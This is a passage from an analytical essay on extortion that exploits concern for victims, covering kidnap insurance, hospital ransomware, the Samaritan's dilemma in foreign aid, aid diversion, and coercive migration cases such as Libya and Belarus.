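A family or company that overpays gets its own hostage back sooner, while future victims and their insurers bear most of the cost, so each payer has a reason to settle early. *Governing kidnap for ransom* (Shortland, 2016) explains how the insurance market Lloyd's of London deals with this problem. About 20 competing firms there write or reinsure all kidnap insurance, using standard contracts and the same approach to negotiation. They share information about ransoms, and Lloyd's can exclude a firm that breaks the rules.

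After a kidnapping, the insurer sends an experienced consultant. The consultant checks that the person making the demand has a living hostage, advises on what to offer, prepares the family for threats of violence, and arranges the handover. The offers have to meet the kidnappers' expectations without making the crime much more profitable than usual. Most cases end with a payment of thousands or tens of thousands of dollars, and Shortland reports that about 98% of insured victims of criminal kidnappings come home safely.

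The 98% partly reflects who the kidnappers are. Criminals who want money have a reason to keep their hostages alive and to be known for releasing them, whereas ISIS sometimes gained more from a filmed execution. The low ransoms are harder to explain this way. Relatives would often give up everything they own, and kidnappers use threats of violence to find out how much that is. The consultant's job is to base the settlement on what the kidnappers will accept rather than on what the family can pay. Deep concern for a hostage doesn't have to lead to a large concession if the negotiator is less desperate and has a reason to consider future victims.

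Terrorist kidnappings work differently because the law keeps insurers out, leaving governments to negotiate. Shortland argues that governments have no clear budget limit, often want a quick settlement, and have no shared system to protect each other from the effects of high payments. This results in multimillion-dollar ransoms, which she says reliably lead to new kidnappings.

### Ransomware in hospitals

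In a ransomware attack, criminals lock an organisation's computers, and often steal its data, then demand money to restore access or keep the data private. When the victim is a hospital, patients bear part of the harm. In *Hacked to Pieces?*, McGlave, Neprash and Nikpay identified 74 attacks that affected 163 American hospitals between 2016 and 2021, and linked them to the records of older and disabled patients insured through Medicare. They compared each attacked hospital with others in the same state but outside its local area, because nearby hospitals take in its displaced patients.

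According to the abstract of the published version, reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *The Effects of Ransomware Attacks on Hospitals and Patients* (2026), the number of patients treated fell by 17–24% in the first week and recovered within three weeks. Among patients already in hospital when an attack began, deaths in hospital rose by 34–38%. SecureWorld (2024) describes this as an increase from about three deaths per 100 patients to four, and reports an estimated 42 to 67 deaths among Medicare patients over the six years. That averages less than one death per attack, but it excludes everyone with other insurance. The working paper found larger effects in severe attacks and among Black patients, and no increase in deaths at neighbouring hospitals.

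These figures measure the harm from an attack, not the harm from refusing to pay. The computers are already down when the demand arrives, so some of the harm happens whatever the hospital decides. The threatened loss is only the extra harm from a slower recovery and any release of patients' records. To estimate it, researchers would have to compare hospitals that paid with similar ones that refused.

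Concern for patients seems to push health providers towards paying. New Hampshire Public Radio (2023) reported on a clinic whose attackers demanded $1.5 million. The clinic's negotiator said it could not go on as it was because people could not be without their health care. They settled on $435,000 over a weekend, and the clinic was running again by the end of Monday. Concern for its patients made the clinic want a quick settlement, but it still negotiated the price down by 71%.

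It is hard to say how common such payments are. Security companies publish estimates, but they see only some cases and sell services to victims. There appears to be no independent estimate of how often hospitals pay, and British officials admit they lack complete information about attacks in their country.

Insurers have done less to control cyber ransoms than kidnapping ransoms. *Insurance as Crime Governance*, written by Shortland, Tom Keatinge and Jamie MacColl for the British defence institute RUSI, compares the two markets. Cyber insurers have not agreed on minimum security standards or on how best to negotiate, and competition between them has discouraged rules that would protect the whole market. King's College London's *From Somali pirates to ransomware* reports Shortland's view that insurers paid the first, small ransoms without question because they wanted their customers back in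 business. She adds that some gangs have state protection, which makes them harder to arrest. Jenkins found that arrests were the most effective measure against kidnappers.

### Bans on payment

A government can try to enforce refusal by making payment illegal. Italy and Colombia both outlawed kidnapping ransoms for a time, with little apparent effect, according to Jenkins. He warns that such laws may drive negotiations underground and turn victims' relatives into criminals, and that many people would find prosecuting those relatives repugnant.

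Britain plans to ban hospitals, schools, councils and operators of critical infrastructure from paying ransomware demands. The government consulted on the idea in January 2025 and confirmed that July that it would go ahead, with support from nearly three-quarters of respondents. The proposal then seemed to stall until the government announced the ban on 3 December 2026. Martin (2026) reports in *UK moves forward on ransomware ban, waters down reporting requirements* that the measure will go into the forthcoming National Security Bill, so as of early December it is not yet law. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Plans Ransomware Payment Ban and Mandatory Reporting For Firms* notes that the announcement gave no timetable and did not explain how the government would enforce the ban.

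Most private companies will still be free to pay. Medium and large organisations will have to report an attack within 72 hours and again after 28 days, but they will not have to disclose a payment until after they make it. The government has dropped an earlier idea to require victims to get a licence before paying.

A ban gives hospital managers another reason not to pay, so they should refuse in more cases, but it doesn't reduce the harm to patients when they do. It helps patients only if attackers stop choosing hospitals, which requires the gangs to believe that the government would enforce the ban even while an emergency department was turning ambulances away. Computer Weekly's *Ransomware bans won’t stop ransomware. Resilience might* argues that attackers would move to private companies, suppliers and smaller firms. Something similar happened in Argentina, where guerrillas switched from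 officials to corporate executives after the government took a hard line. A security executive quoted in Infosecurity Magazine adds that many public bodies already had policies against paying. If attackers know this and attack them anyway, a law may do little more to deter them.

The British plan could provide better evidence than the kidnapping records, because it will forbid some organisations to pay and leave others free to do so. If attacks on hospitals and councils fell relative to attacks on similar private organisations, that would suggest the ban had redirected the gangs. Total attacks would have to fall to show that it had deterred them.

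### Depth of concern and willingness to pay

These comparisons between governments and firms are a more direct test of willingness to pay than of concern for the hostages. A government that refuses to pay does not necessarily care less about its hostages. In 1970 guerrillas in Uruguay kidnapped Dan Mitrione, an American adviser, and demanded the release of 150 prisoners. According to Jenkins, the United States urged Uruguay to make every effort to save him, and considered paying a ransom disguised as a reward for information. The guerrillas killed him after ten days. Three years later the United States adopted its policy of refusal, and nothing suggests that it valued its diplomats less by then.

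Relatives care about a hostage as intensely as anyone, and in the United States they routinely pay ransoms, often with the FBI's help. Yet kidnapping for ransom is uncommon there because kidnappers expect to be caught and severely punished. Intense concern and a known willingness to pay are therefore not enough to make extortion frequent. In Colombia in the 1990s, where the police were weak, the same concern supported a large kidnapping industry.

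Concern for strangers can also lead people to pay ransoms. In the 17th and 18th centuries, churches in American ports collected "redemption money" from their congregations to free sailors from pirates, and two Spanish religious orders specialised in ransoming captives. Jenkins's account does not show whether this generosity led to more captures.

A target's vulnerability to extortion may depend as much on which people it feels responsible for as on how strongly it feels. When foreign companies withdrew their expatriate managers from Argentina, the guerrillas kidnapped local employees instead, and the companies felt equally obliged to negotiate for them. A company that cared only about its own nationals would have escaped this pressure, but its local staff would have been no safer from kidnappers who didn't know this.

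Ransomware attacks on hospitals are the best hint that threateners look for targets with vulnerable dependants. McGlave and colleagues cite documents showing that large ransomware gangs deliberately targeted health care during the COVID-19 pandemic. But hospitals also use old software and employ many people who open emails in a hurry, so the gangs may have chosen them because they were easy to break into. Only about 4% of American hospitals suffered an attack between 2016 and 2021.

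Private kidnap consultants may already have the records needed to separate these explanations in kidnapping cases. Some firms have kept databases of demands, negotiating tactics, length of captivity and final settlements. Researchers could use them to check whether families concede more than employers to the same gangs, after allowing for how much each could afford.

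## The Samaritan's dilemma and the manipulation of humanitarian aid

In 1975, the American economist James Buchanan asked what happens when the people receiving help know that the helper will not refuse. His essay, reprinted as Buchanan (2025), *The Samaritan's Dilemma*, describes a game between a helper and a recipient. The table gives the payoffs in its main version, as Sescon reproduces them in *The conditional altruist and the Samaritan's dilemma*. Each cell lists the helper's payoff first, with 4 as the best outcome and 1 as the worst.

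| | Recipient works more | Recipient works less |
|---|---|---|
| Helper helps | 4, 3 | 3, 4 |
| Helper does not help | 2, 2 | 1, 1 |

The helper is better off helping no matter what the recipient does. Helping raises her payoff from 2 to 4 if he works more, and from 1 to 3 if he works less. He knows this, so he expects help either way and works less.

She could get her best outcome by committing to help only if he works more. He would then get 3 by working more and 1 by working less, so he would work more. But if he works less anyway, she gets 1 by keeping the commitment and 3 by breaking it, so she will not want to keep it. Committing never to help would also make him work more, but she would get only 2, which is less than the 3 she gets when he exploits her.

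Buchanan's numbers only rank the outcomes. If we treat them as amounts, the recipient works more once he thinks there is more than a one-in-three chance that the Samaritan will refuse to help an idle person. One refusal lowers her payoff by 2, and each later round in which he works more raises it by 1, so refusing leaves her better off if it changes his behaviour for at least three rounds.

As with the chain store, this reasoning breaks down if both sides know when the game will end. Development aid is supposed to end the need for aid, but Kumar (2014) notes in *Samaritan's Dilemma, Time-Inconsistency and Foreign Aid*, a review of theoretical models, that a threat to withhold aid is credible only if both sides expect that need to continue indefinitely.

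Buchanan thought modern people had become too soft to withhold help. According to a ProMarket article about his essay, his helper gets no satisfaction from giving itself and helps in order to change what the recipient does. She still suffers if she refuses, because she has to watch him go hungry. Someone who cares only about suffering might not mind idleness in itself, but has reason to mind it if idle recipients use up help that others need.

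*Altruism and Strategic Courage. Inside Buchanan's Samaritan's Dilemma* explicitly adds altruism to the model. More altruistic helpers are less likely to refuse help and accept short-term pain for a better long-term result. This gives some theoretical support to the claim that deeper concern makes people easier to exploit. But altruism alone does not produce the dilemma, since the helper must also dislike helping someone who makes no effort in return.

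In Buchanan's other version, which he called passive, the helper prefers to help only people who are not coping. It has two stable outcomes. Either the recipient works and gets no help, or he stops working and gets help. Each side therefore gains by committing first, and Sescon calls the helper's position "ransom-like".

### Idleness, starvation and tolls

A recipient who works less than he could takes advantage of the helper but does not extort her, because he does not threaten to leave her worse off than if he had done nothing.

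A ruler who starves people to attract aid comes much closer to extortion. His victims are worse off than if he had left them alone, and a donor who cares about them is also worse off by her own values. He may never state a demand, but he causes the suffering because he expects someone to pay to relieve it, much like the bird-catcher who traps extra birds for customers who will pay to free them.

An armed group that charges aid workers for access to hungry people may also be practising extortion. If the group caused the hunger by besieging a town, this is clearly extortion. If a drought caused it, the group still leaves people worse off by stopping lorries that would otherwise have got through. Groups also charge for guarding lorries against bandits. Sometimes the guards are the bandits, but if the service is real, the fee is closer to trade.

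Refusing to help an idle recipient gives him a reason to change, because he is the one who goes without. But when a donor refuses to deal with a ruler or a militia, the people who go hungry are not the ones who made the demand.

### Aid to governments

Svensson, in *When Is Foreign Aid Policy Credible?*, applied the Samaritan's dilemma to foreign aid. Donors give partly according to how poor people are, so a government that reduces poverty can expect less aid. Donors can sign contracts that require reforms, but if the government breaks the terms, they still want to help the poor and so don't want to enforce the contract. The World Bank version of the paper includes preliminary statistical work that supports this account.

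Kumar describes a simple model of the same problem by the economists Lindbeck and Weibull, in which a poor country decides how much to save and a donor then decides how much to give. The country saves too little because each unit it saves reduces the aid it later receives. Both would be better off if the donor could fix the same amount of aid in advance.

Aid can even leave the poor worse off than no aid would. Kumar shows this with a model based on one by Pedersen, in which a government divides resources between an elite and the poor. Suppose the donor and the recipient country have 100 units each. The donor cares as much about the poor as about itself, and the government gives the poor half as much weight as the elite. The table applies Kumar's example values to this case and adds two situations in which the government cannot divert the aid.

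| Situation | Elite | Poor | Donor |
|---|---|---|---|
| No aid | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Government keeps giving the poor 20 and cannot touch the aid | 80 | 60 | 60 |
| Government stops giving and cannot touch the aid | 100 | 50 | 50 |
| Government can also take the aid | 178 | 11 | 11 |

When the government stops giving the poor its own 20 units, the donor raises its aid from 40 to 50. The poor lose 10 units but still have far more than they would without aid. In the last row, the donor gives about 89 units and the government takes about 78 of them. The donor still gives this much because each unit it withheld would leave the poor even worse off. The donor is equally compassionate in every row, so with these values, serious harm depends on whether the government can take the aid.

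Blouin and Pallage, whose model Kumar also describes, consider rulers who tax away everything their people have above subsistence. If food agencies are ready to step in, such a ruler can leave people with less than they need to survive and wait for the agencies to make up the difference. The agencies' presence therefore increases the number of man-made famines. Blouin and Pallage show that donors can improve matters by giving gifts to rulers who do not starve their people and denying aid to those who do. However, the gifts somewhat resemble protection money, and the people denied aid are already starving.

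Agencies may also go on paying for reasons unrelated to compassion. Kumar reports that donors often judge an aid agency by how much it spends and how quickly, so its staff are under pressure to release the money however the recipient behaves. *The Samaritan's Dilemma*, a book by Gibson, Andersson and colleagues on the political economy of aid, notes that few aid programmes outlast donor support. The same researchers had earlier studied Sida, the Swedish aid agency, conducting 177 interviews in Sweden, India and Zambia. That study, *Aid, Incentives, and Sustainability* (Ostrom, Gibson and colleagues), recommended that Sida give its staff reasons to learn which projects last, and give more control of projects to their intended beneficiaries.

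### Whether help reduces effort

Sescon argues that the dilemma arises only when help replaces the recipient's own effort. In his example, a farming family works four hours a day and still has too little to eat. If a donor gives the family more food than it lacks, the family may cut its work to two hours. If the donor instead provides a tractor and training, and the family has spare land to farm, the family may work eight hours. A family without spare land may rent the tractor out and work less.

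Sescon tested this with survey data on households in the Philippines. Larger transfers were generally associated with shorter working hours, as the dilemma predicts, but with longer hours among people who already worked a great deal. These associations don't establish causation, and the first may arise partly because relatives send more to people who cannot find work.

The earlier empirical studies that Sescon lists mostly estimate how far aid to countries or farmers displaces what they would have done for themselves. They show that help sometimes reduces effort, but they do not test whether more compassionate helpers lose more, which would require having people play Buchanan's game and varying how much the helper cares.

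### Food aid and civil war

If armed groups can steal aid or charge for letting it through, aid might also prolong wars. Simply comparing conflict in countries that receive more and less aid cannot test this, because donors send food to countries already at war. Aid and conflict would be correlated even if aid had no effect.

Nathan Nunn and Nancy Qian (2014), in *US Food Aid and Civil Conflict*, looked for changes in aid that were unrelated to conditions in the recipient countries. When good weather produced a large American wheat harvest, the US government bought part of the surplus to support prices and shipped more food abroad the next year, especially to countries that regularly received it. Nunn and Qian asked whether conflict increased more in regular recipients than in occasional ones after large harvests. If the harvest affects conflict abroad only through food aid, any difference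 should be the effect of the aid.

Nunn and Qian studied 125 countries from 1971 to 2006. More food aid increased the number of country-years with civil conflict and made conflicts last longer, but it had no robust effect on whether they started. The effect was strongest in countries with a recent history of civil war. Nunn and Qian suggest that theft is the main explanation, since food has to travel long distances through areas where armed men can seize it.

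In *Revisiting the Effect of Food Aid on Conflict*, Paul Christian and Christopher Barrett (2017) object that the estimated effect reflects a coincidence of long-term trends. American wheat production rose for part of the period and later fell. Civil conflict followed the same pattern, but more sharply among the regular recipients. Comparing regular with occasional recipients in years of high and low production will therefore show a link even if the wheat had no effect on conflict.

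To show this, Christian and Barrett shuffled the amounts of food aid among the regular recipients, so that a country's figure no longer matched the aid it had received. The method still indicated that aid increased conflict. They also replaced wheat production with sales of audio cassettes, which rose and fell over roughly the same decades, and got a similar result, even though cassette sales are not a plausible cause of civil wars in the countries that received American wheat.

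In their simulations, the method could produce a positive result even when aid had reduced conflict. The criticism undermines the estimate but does not show that food aid is harmless. Thirty-six years of data contain only one or two such long swings, so this method is unlikely to separate them from the effect of wheat. In any case, an average across 125 countries would not show whether anyone had deliberately starved people to attract aid.

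### Somalia, Ethiopia and Afghanistan

Official inquiries give better evidence of how people divert aid, but not of how often they do. In January 2010 the World Food Programme (WFP), the United Nations food agency, suspended its work in much of southern Somalia. Armed groups there had demanded, among other things, that it dismiss its female staff and pay $20,000 every six months for security. Two months later the UN's Monitoring Group on Somalia estimated that up to half of WFP's food in the country was being diverted to contractors, local partners and armed groups. WFP disputed the estimate.

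A UN investigation in 2023 found that aid was still being diverted, though in a different form. According to the news organisation Devex, which obtained the confidential report, investigators found diversion at all 55 camps for displaced people where they collected data. "Gatekeepers", who control land and entry to the camps, made residents hand over up to half of the cash they received. Those who refused risked eviction, arrest or removal from the list of recipients. The European Commission temporarily suspended its funding for WFP in Somalia.

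The gatekeepers extort the displaced people themselves, whose ordinary concern for their own shelter and safety is enough to make the demands work. Donors are involved because their concern for the displaced brings money into the camps. A gatekeeper can collect more when he has more residents, so he gains by attracting people and keeping them there.

In June 2023 the US Agency for International Development (USAID) suspended food aid to all of Ethiopia after finding what it called a widespread and coordinated campaign of diversion. A briefing for donors said that federal and regional government bodies seemed to be organising the diversion and that military units were among those who benefited. The Ethiopian government rejected the accusation and agreed to a joint investigation. Officials seem to have exploited hunger that war and drought had already caused, and nothing in this evidence shows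 that they made people hungry to attract aid.

SIGAR, the American auditor for Afghanistan, reported in May 2024 that organisations carrying out US-funded work had paid the Taliban at least $10.9 million since August 2021 in taxes, fees, duties and utility bills. SIGAR thought the true figure was probably much higher, because it had no comparable data on payments by UN agencies, which had received large sums from the United States. Most governments collect taxes and charge for utilities, so only part of this money, if any, is the price of access, but an agency that refuses to pay still cannot work.

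How large a loss should an agency accept? Let d be the share of the food that others take. Let r be the good that the same food would do elsewhere, as a fraction of the good it would do here if all of it arrived. Let h be the harm that each diverted unit causes, for instance by feeding fighters, as a fraction of the good a delivered unit does. Delivering here is at least as good as going elsewhere when

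d ≤ (1 − r)/(1 + h)

If the food would do 70% as much good elsewhere and diversion causes no further harm, the agency should accept losses of up to 30%. If each diverted unit does half as much harm as a delivered unit does good, the limit falls to 20%.

Extra weight on suffering cancels out here, as it did for Bob when his money would otherwise have relieved suffering. Having no alternative use for the aid matters much more. An agency whose mandate covers a single country may have nowhere else to take the food, so its r is zero. If it also ignores the harm done by diverted food, it will deliver even if only one sack reaches the victims. A threatener should therefore prefer to target an agency that cares about one group of victims rather than one that cares about victims everywhere. This calculation leaves out the effect of giving in on future demands, which lowers the limit for both agencies.

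### Rebels who hope for rescue

Military intervention to protect civilians may create a similar problem. Alan Kuperman (2008), in *The Moral Hazard of Humanitarian Intervention*, argues that it encourages weak groups to rebel. Moral hazard is the tendency to take more risks when someone else will bear part of the loss, as when insured people take less care of their property. Here, he argues, rebels who could not win alone attack a stronger state because they expect that it will retaliate against civilians and that other countries will then intervene. The intervention often comes too late for many of the civilians, or does not come at all.

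Kuperman's main evidence comes from the Balkans. In 1992 the leaders of Bosnia's Muslims pursued independence from Yugoslavia, although Serb forces were much better armed. He argues that the Muslim leaders rejected compromises that might have kept the peace because they expected other countries to recognise Bosnia and protect it. Other countries soon recognised Bosnia, but NATO did not begin its decisive air campaign until 1995, when most of the war's roughly 100,000 victims were already dead.

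In Kosovo, ethnic Albanians mostly resisted Serbian rule peacefully for much of the 1990s. The Kosovo Liberation Army then began attacking Serbian police and officials. Hashim Thaçi, one of its leaders, later told the BBC that they had known armed action would bring retaliation against civilians. Serbian forces did retaliate, and NATO began bombing in March 1999. During the bombing, Serbian forces drove hundreds of thousands of Albanians out of Kosovo, but the rebels eventually got what they wanted.

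The rebels rely on another party to harm the civilians and do not threaten to do so themselves, so their method is not extortion. The rescuers are still in much the same position as the helper in Buchanan's game. Once civilians are dying, intervening may be the best choice, but the expectation of intervention may have helped cause the deaths.

Kuperman suggests that other countries should refuse to help armed rebels unless the state's retaliation is grossly disproportionate, and should do more for groups that protest peacefully. But a cynical rebel would try to provoke exactly this kind of retaliation.

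In *On the Limits of Moral Hazard* (2012), Alex Bellamy and Paul D. Williams find little support for the theory beyond a few disputed cases. They focus on the "responsibility to protect", the principle adopted by UN member states in 2005 that other countries should act when a government fails to protect its people from mass atrocities. If the theory were right, rebellions and atrocities should have become more common as the principle spread, but Bellamy and Williams find no such increase. They also argue that intervention is too rare for rebels to count on, and that most rebellions have other causes, such as repression and weak government.

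The rarity of intervention is a weaker objection than it seems, because leaders who gain power from an intervention and suffer little of the retaliation may gamble on a small chance of rescue. The trend evidence also looks less reassuring than it did in 2012, because armed conflicts became more numerous over the following decade. But that increase does not support Kuperman either, since confidence in Western intervention was, if anything, declining after the 2011 intervention in Libya.

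The argument about causes is stronger. Thaçi's remark shows that rebel leaders foresaw the retaliation and went ahead, but not that they would have remained peaceful if they had been sure NATO would stay out. By 1998 they had other reasons to fight, including years of Serbian repression and the 1995 Bosnian peace agreement's failure to address Kosovo. To test the theory properly, researchers would need to include groups that hoped for rescue but did not rebel, and groups that rebelled without hope of it. On the present evidence, the prospect of intervention probably influenced some decisions in the Balkans, but it is a poor general explanation of civil war.

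### Who bears the cost of refusing

The usual remedy is to attach conditions to aid. According to Kumar, the evidence suggests this has largely failed, because donors have kept paying governments that did not carry out the promised reforms. Conditions may work better when they are narrow and donors act together. In Yemen, the Houthi authorities proposed a 2% levy on aid projects and dropped the idea in February 2020, after donors threatened to cut their support. Because the levy was new, its supporters could give it up without losing anything they already had, while officials who live on diverted food have more to lose.

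Suspending aid puts more pressure on those who divert it, but it first harms the people they are taking it from. Suppose that a fifth of the food aid in a country is diverted, and that a five-month suspension persuades the authorities to stop taking it. Because people had been receiving 80% of the food, the suspension deprives them of the equivalent of four months' full supply. The reform then adds a fifth of a month's supply each month, so they need 20 months to make up the loss. If half the food had been diverted, they would need only five. Neither figure includes people who die during the suspension, whom later deliveries cannot help, or the good the withheld food might do elsewhere.

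In Ethiopia the suspension lasted roughly this long for most recipients. USAID resumed nationwide deliveries in late 2023, after new arrangements for registering recipients and tracking food. Local officials in the northern region of Tigray attributed more than a thousand deaths from hunger to the pause. Nobody can check exactly how many of them the food would have prevented, but the dead probably did not include the officials who had been stealing it.

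About 258,000 people died in the famine and food crisis in southern Somalia between late 2010 and early 2012, according to a study commissioned by the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization and an American famine-warning service. Drought, war, high food prices and restrictions imposed by the armed group al-Shabaab all contributed, so WFP's withdrawal can't be blamed for the whole toll. But the withdrawal did not make al-Shabaab more accommodating, and the group banned WFP from its territory soon afterwards.

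A single agency's refusal may also achieve little if others take its place. In 1994 the French section of Médecins Sans Frontières, a medical charity, left the camps for Rwandan refugees in what was then Zaire, because people responsible for the genocide controlled the camps and were living off the aid. Most other agencies stayed, and the killers remained in the camps. A joint withdrawal would have had more force, but it would also have left the refugees with nobody to treat them.

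Agencies can try to bypass the people who divert aid by registering recipients independently, tracking deliveries, or paying recipients directly. This avoids the harm that withholding all aid would do to the hungry, although the checks take money and time. They can also fail. The Somali gatekeepers took cash from people who had already received it, so a perfect record of who was paid would not have stopped them. Rulers can expel an agency that tries to work around them, and local staff may face anger from people who lose out.

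A donor can also make refusal credible by letting someone else decide. Kumar reports two opposing results on whom the donor should choose. In a model by Svensson, the poor do better if the donor hands its budget to an agency less averse to poverty than itself, because recipient governments then expect less rescue and do more themselves. Hagen showed that this depends on the recipient countries being equally productive. If they are not, a less poverty-averse agency sends more of the aid to the productive countries, where it achieves more, and leaves the poor elsewhere with very little. The donor may then do better with an agency more averse to poverty than itself.

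## Case studies of migration pressure and human shields

A ruler who starves people to attract aid has to wait for donors to respond. He can put more direct pressure on another state by sending people to its border, or by placing civilians where its bombs would fall. In both cases, his leverage depends partly on the other government caring about foreigners, or claiming to.

### Greenhill's study of coercive migration

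The political scientist Kelly Greenhill published the first systematic study of migration as a means of coercion, *Weapons of Mass Migration*, in 2010. She counts cases in which someone deliberately created, manipulated or threatened a movement of people across a border to win political, military or economic concessions from another state. Governments also drive people out to seize their land, get rid of dissidents or gain an advantage in war. Greenhill classes these expulsions separately, but one expulsion can serve several purposes.

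Her count begins in 1951, the year of the UN Refugee Convention, because the post-war rules on protecting refugees gave threateners something new to exploit. Between then and 2006 she finds at least 56 attempts, involving groups of several thousand to more than 10 million people, and she lists another eight cases as indeterminate. This comes to about one attempt a year, compared with 4.8 territorial disputes between states and 0.68 civil wars a year.

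Greenhill divides the threateners into three kinds. "Generators" create a movement of people or threaten to, "agents provocateurs" provoke someone else into creating one, and "opportunists" exploit a movement that others began. Only the first two clearly fit the definition of extortion used so far, because an opportunist who offers to stop a movement he did not start may be selling a service.

According to an article by Greenhill reproduced in Fabius Maximus' *How to use refugees as geopolitical weapons, brutal but effective* (2015), threateners got most or all of what they wanted in 32 of 56 attempts (about 57%) and at least some of it in 41 (about 73%). The United States was the most frequent target, followed by the liberal democracies of Western Europe.

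This fits the idea that humane states are easier to exploit, but democracies differ from other states in ways besides their concern for refugees. They tend to be rich, so they have more to concede, and many migrants want to live in them. Threatening to send migrants to a poor dictatorship would often not work, even if its government cared deeply about them.

### Hypocrisy costs

Greenhill describes two ways migration puts pressure on a state. A large influx can exceed what the state can absorb. It can also set people who want to honour the country's commitments to refugees against people who don't want to bear the burden. A government caught between them may prefer to concede to the threatener.

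Refusing entry can expose such a government to what Greenhill calls hypocrisy costs. She defines these in an interview with E-International Relations (2023) as damage to a government's reputation when its actions visibly contradict the liberal values or international norms it professes. In the mid-1980s, for example, East Germany pressured West Germany by bringing in migrants from Asia, who then crossed to the West. One observer noted that when West Germans complained about the migrants, their country could be portrayed as racist and as violating its own constitution.

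A government can face hypocrisy costs without caring about suffering if it has made public promises and fears being caught breaking them. It can also reduce these costs without reducing suffering, for instance by paying another country to hold migrants out of sight. Someone who cares about the migrants themselves gains nothing from hiding them. A government that cares about refugees but has never said so faces no hypocrisy costs, because it has no public promise to break.

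Concern for migrants can even protect a target. Greenhill points out that a state can remove much of the threatener's leverage by taking everyone in. The target can admit the migrants or turn them away, so the threatened loss is the loss from whichever option it considers less bad. The table shows the most that each of three targets would concede if it were sure the migrants would otherwise come. Losses are measured in resources, which each target values linearly.

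| Target | Loss from admitting people | Loss from turning them away | Largest concession |
|---|---|---|---|
| Welcoming | 10 | 80 | 10 |
| Divided | 60 | 50 | 50 |
| Indifferent | 60 | 5 | 5 |

The divided government is the most exposed, although the welcoming one cares more about the migrants. Suppose that 30 of the 50 units the divided government would lose by turning people away are hypocrisy costs. If voters stop minding broken promises, the most it would concede falls from 50 to 20, even if it cares about the migrants as much as before.

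A threatener can still get more from the welcoming state by sending more people than it can handle, or by hurting them before they arrive. Admitting refugees does not undo a violent expulsion or save people who drown on the way. A threat to hurt migrants therefore works on someone who cares only about suffering, while a threat merely to send them works mainly on people who don't want them to come.

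Hypocrisy costs are neither necessary nor sufficient for this kind of coercion. Greenhill argues that fear of an influx of North Koreans has tempered China's policy towards North Korea, although China is not a liberal democracy. She also thinks these costs have fallen. Tufts Hemispheres' *Book Review* (2026) quotes her as saying they now play "a substantially diminished role in many cases".

### Libya's demands on the European Union

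The Libyan leader Muammar Gaddafi used this tactic repeatedly. By the autumn of 2004 about 9,000 people had landed on the small Italian island of Lampedusa, 1,600 of them in the month before Libya reached an agreement with the European Union. In the article reproduced by Fabius Maximus, Greenhill says that only the EU's promise to lift its last sanctions persuaded Gaddafi to reduce the flow. He obtained more money and equipment in 2006 and 2008, and reached another agreement in late 2010.

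In early 2011 Gaddafi told the EU to stop supporting the protesters who had risen against him, or he would end his cooperation on migration. European leaders expected between 750,000 and a million people to come. This time they did not give in. Several European states joined the NATO air campaign against his forces, and rebels killed him that October. Europe's earlier concessions had been fairly small, but abandoning the uprising would have been a much larger one.

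The 2004 case also shows that it is hard to decide what counts as a success. Libya had given up its programmes for weapons of mass destruction in December 2003 and had agreed to compensate the families of those killed in the Lockerbie bombing. Both steps gave European governments reasons to end the sanctions regardless of migration. Italy also wanted Libya to be able to buy equipment for patrolling its coast. The publisher's summary of Greenhill's book makes the weaker, more defensible claim that the decision resulted "at least in part" from migration pressure.

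It is also unclear whether Gaddafi was threatening a harm or withholding a benefit. If Libya had no duty to police its coast for Europe, he was charging for a service, but if his officials encouraged boats to leave, his conduct was much closer to extortion.

### Problems with the coding

Other cases raise similar doubts, because researchers have to infer both what a government wanted and why its target gave way. In 1972 Idi Amin expelled most of Uganda's Asians, apparently to take their property. Greenhill treats the expulsion as an attempt at coercion too. About 50,000 of the Asians held British passports, and Amin was trying to stop Britain from reducing its military aid. He allowed 90 days before the expulsion took effect. Greenhill interprets the delay as an opportunity for Britain to change its mind, but it could simply have been a deadline for people to leave.

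Greenhill's figures don't depend much on the eight indeterminate cases. If all eight were attempts that failed completely, the rate of at least partial success would fall from 73% to 64%. Failed threats made in private could matter more, since officials have little reason to publicise them. If there were as many of these as cases on the list, the rate would be 37%.

The 56 attempts are also not fully independent. Cuba appears three times, in 1965, 1980 and 1994, and a government that has succeeded once is more likely to try again. Greenhill warns that the success rate may be high because threateners choose only targets they consider highly vulnerable. We therefore can't infer from the figures how often a threat against an average state would work.

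### Belarus and the European Union

In mid-2021 Alexander Lukashenko, the ruler of Belarus, announced that his country would no longer stop migrants from travelling west. According to taz's *Urteil zu Pushbacks*, he was retaliating against EU economic sanctions. Belarus gave tourist visas to people who would otherwise never have gone there, and its security forces took them to the borders of Poland, Latvia and Lithuania. *Migrants as a Weapons System* (2023) cites reports that travel agents had promised the migrants easy access to the EU.

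The three countries sent many of them back. Doughty Street Chambers' *Landmark hearings at the Grand Chamber* describes Latvia's Order 518 of August 2021, which declared an emergency in the border regions, required the immediate return of people who had crossed irregularly, and allowed officials to use force. Belarus often refused to let people back in, so some camped between the two sides for weeks. One group of 32 Afghans was stuck at the Polish border from August to October 2021. The Asylum Information Database's *Access to the territory and push backs* reports that they had no food, water, medical help or shelter, and that officials ignored their requests for protection.

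The EU kept its sanctions, added more in December 2021, and pressed airlines to stop carrying migrants to Minsk. Belarus eventually took many of the stranded people back and deported them to their home countries.

Whether Lukashenko failed depends on what he wanted. *Migrants as a Weapons System* describes the crisis as an attempt to force concessions from EU states. In her 2023 interview, Greenhill stresses his wish to punish the EU and embarrass its members. *The Greenhill Approach and the Taxology of Instrumentalized Migration* argues that he was doing both. If he wanted to embarrass the EU, it could not deter him just by refusing concessions, because photographs of guards forcing families back into a freezing forest gave him what he wanted.

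#### The legal response

In 2024 the EU adopted a regulation that lets member states temporarily lower their asylum standards when another state exploits migration in this way. For example, they may take longer to register people and may process more claims at the border under conditions close to detention.

The Grand Chamber of the European Court of Human Rights went further on 24 November 2026, when it decided cases against all three countries. Under its earlier case law, a state that returned asylum seekers without examining their claims had to check that the receiving country offered an adequate asylum procedure. According to the European Law Blog's *The Grand Chamber’s Instrumentalisation Judgments*, the Court no longer requires this check when the receiving country is the one exploiting the migrants. Border guards need only identify people who are evidently vulnerable, such as children,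 and people with specific grounds for claiming that they face a real and immediate threat to life or risk of ill-treatment.

Under this test, Latvia violated the ban on inhuman treatment by returning five children and the relatives with them. Poland violated it by removing a man while a temporary order from the Court protected him. The judges found, by 11 votes to 6, that Lithuania had not violated the ban by returning four Cubans, although it had detained them unlawfully. Pozirk's *European court orders Poland, Latvia and Lithuania to compensate migrants over pushbacks* (2026) puts the total compensation at €182,500. More than 30 similar cases were still pending, according to dpa-AFX's *ROUNDUP 2* (2026).

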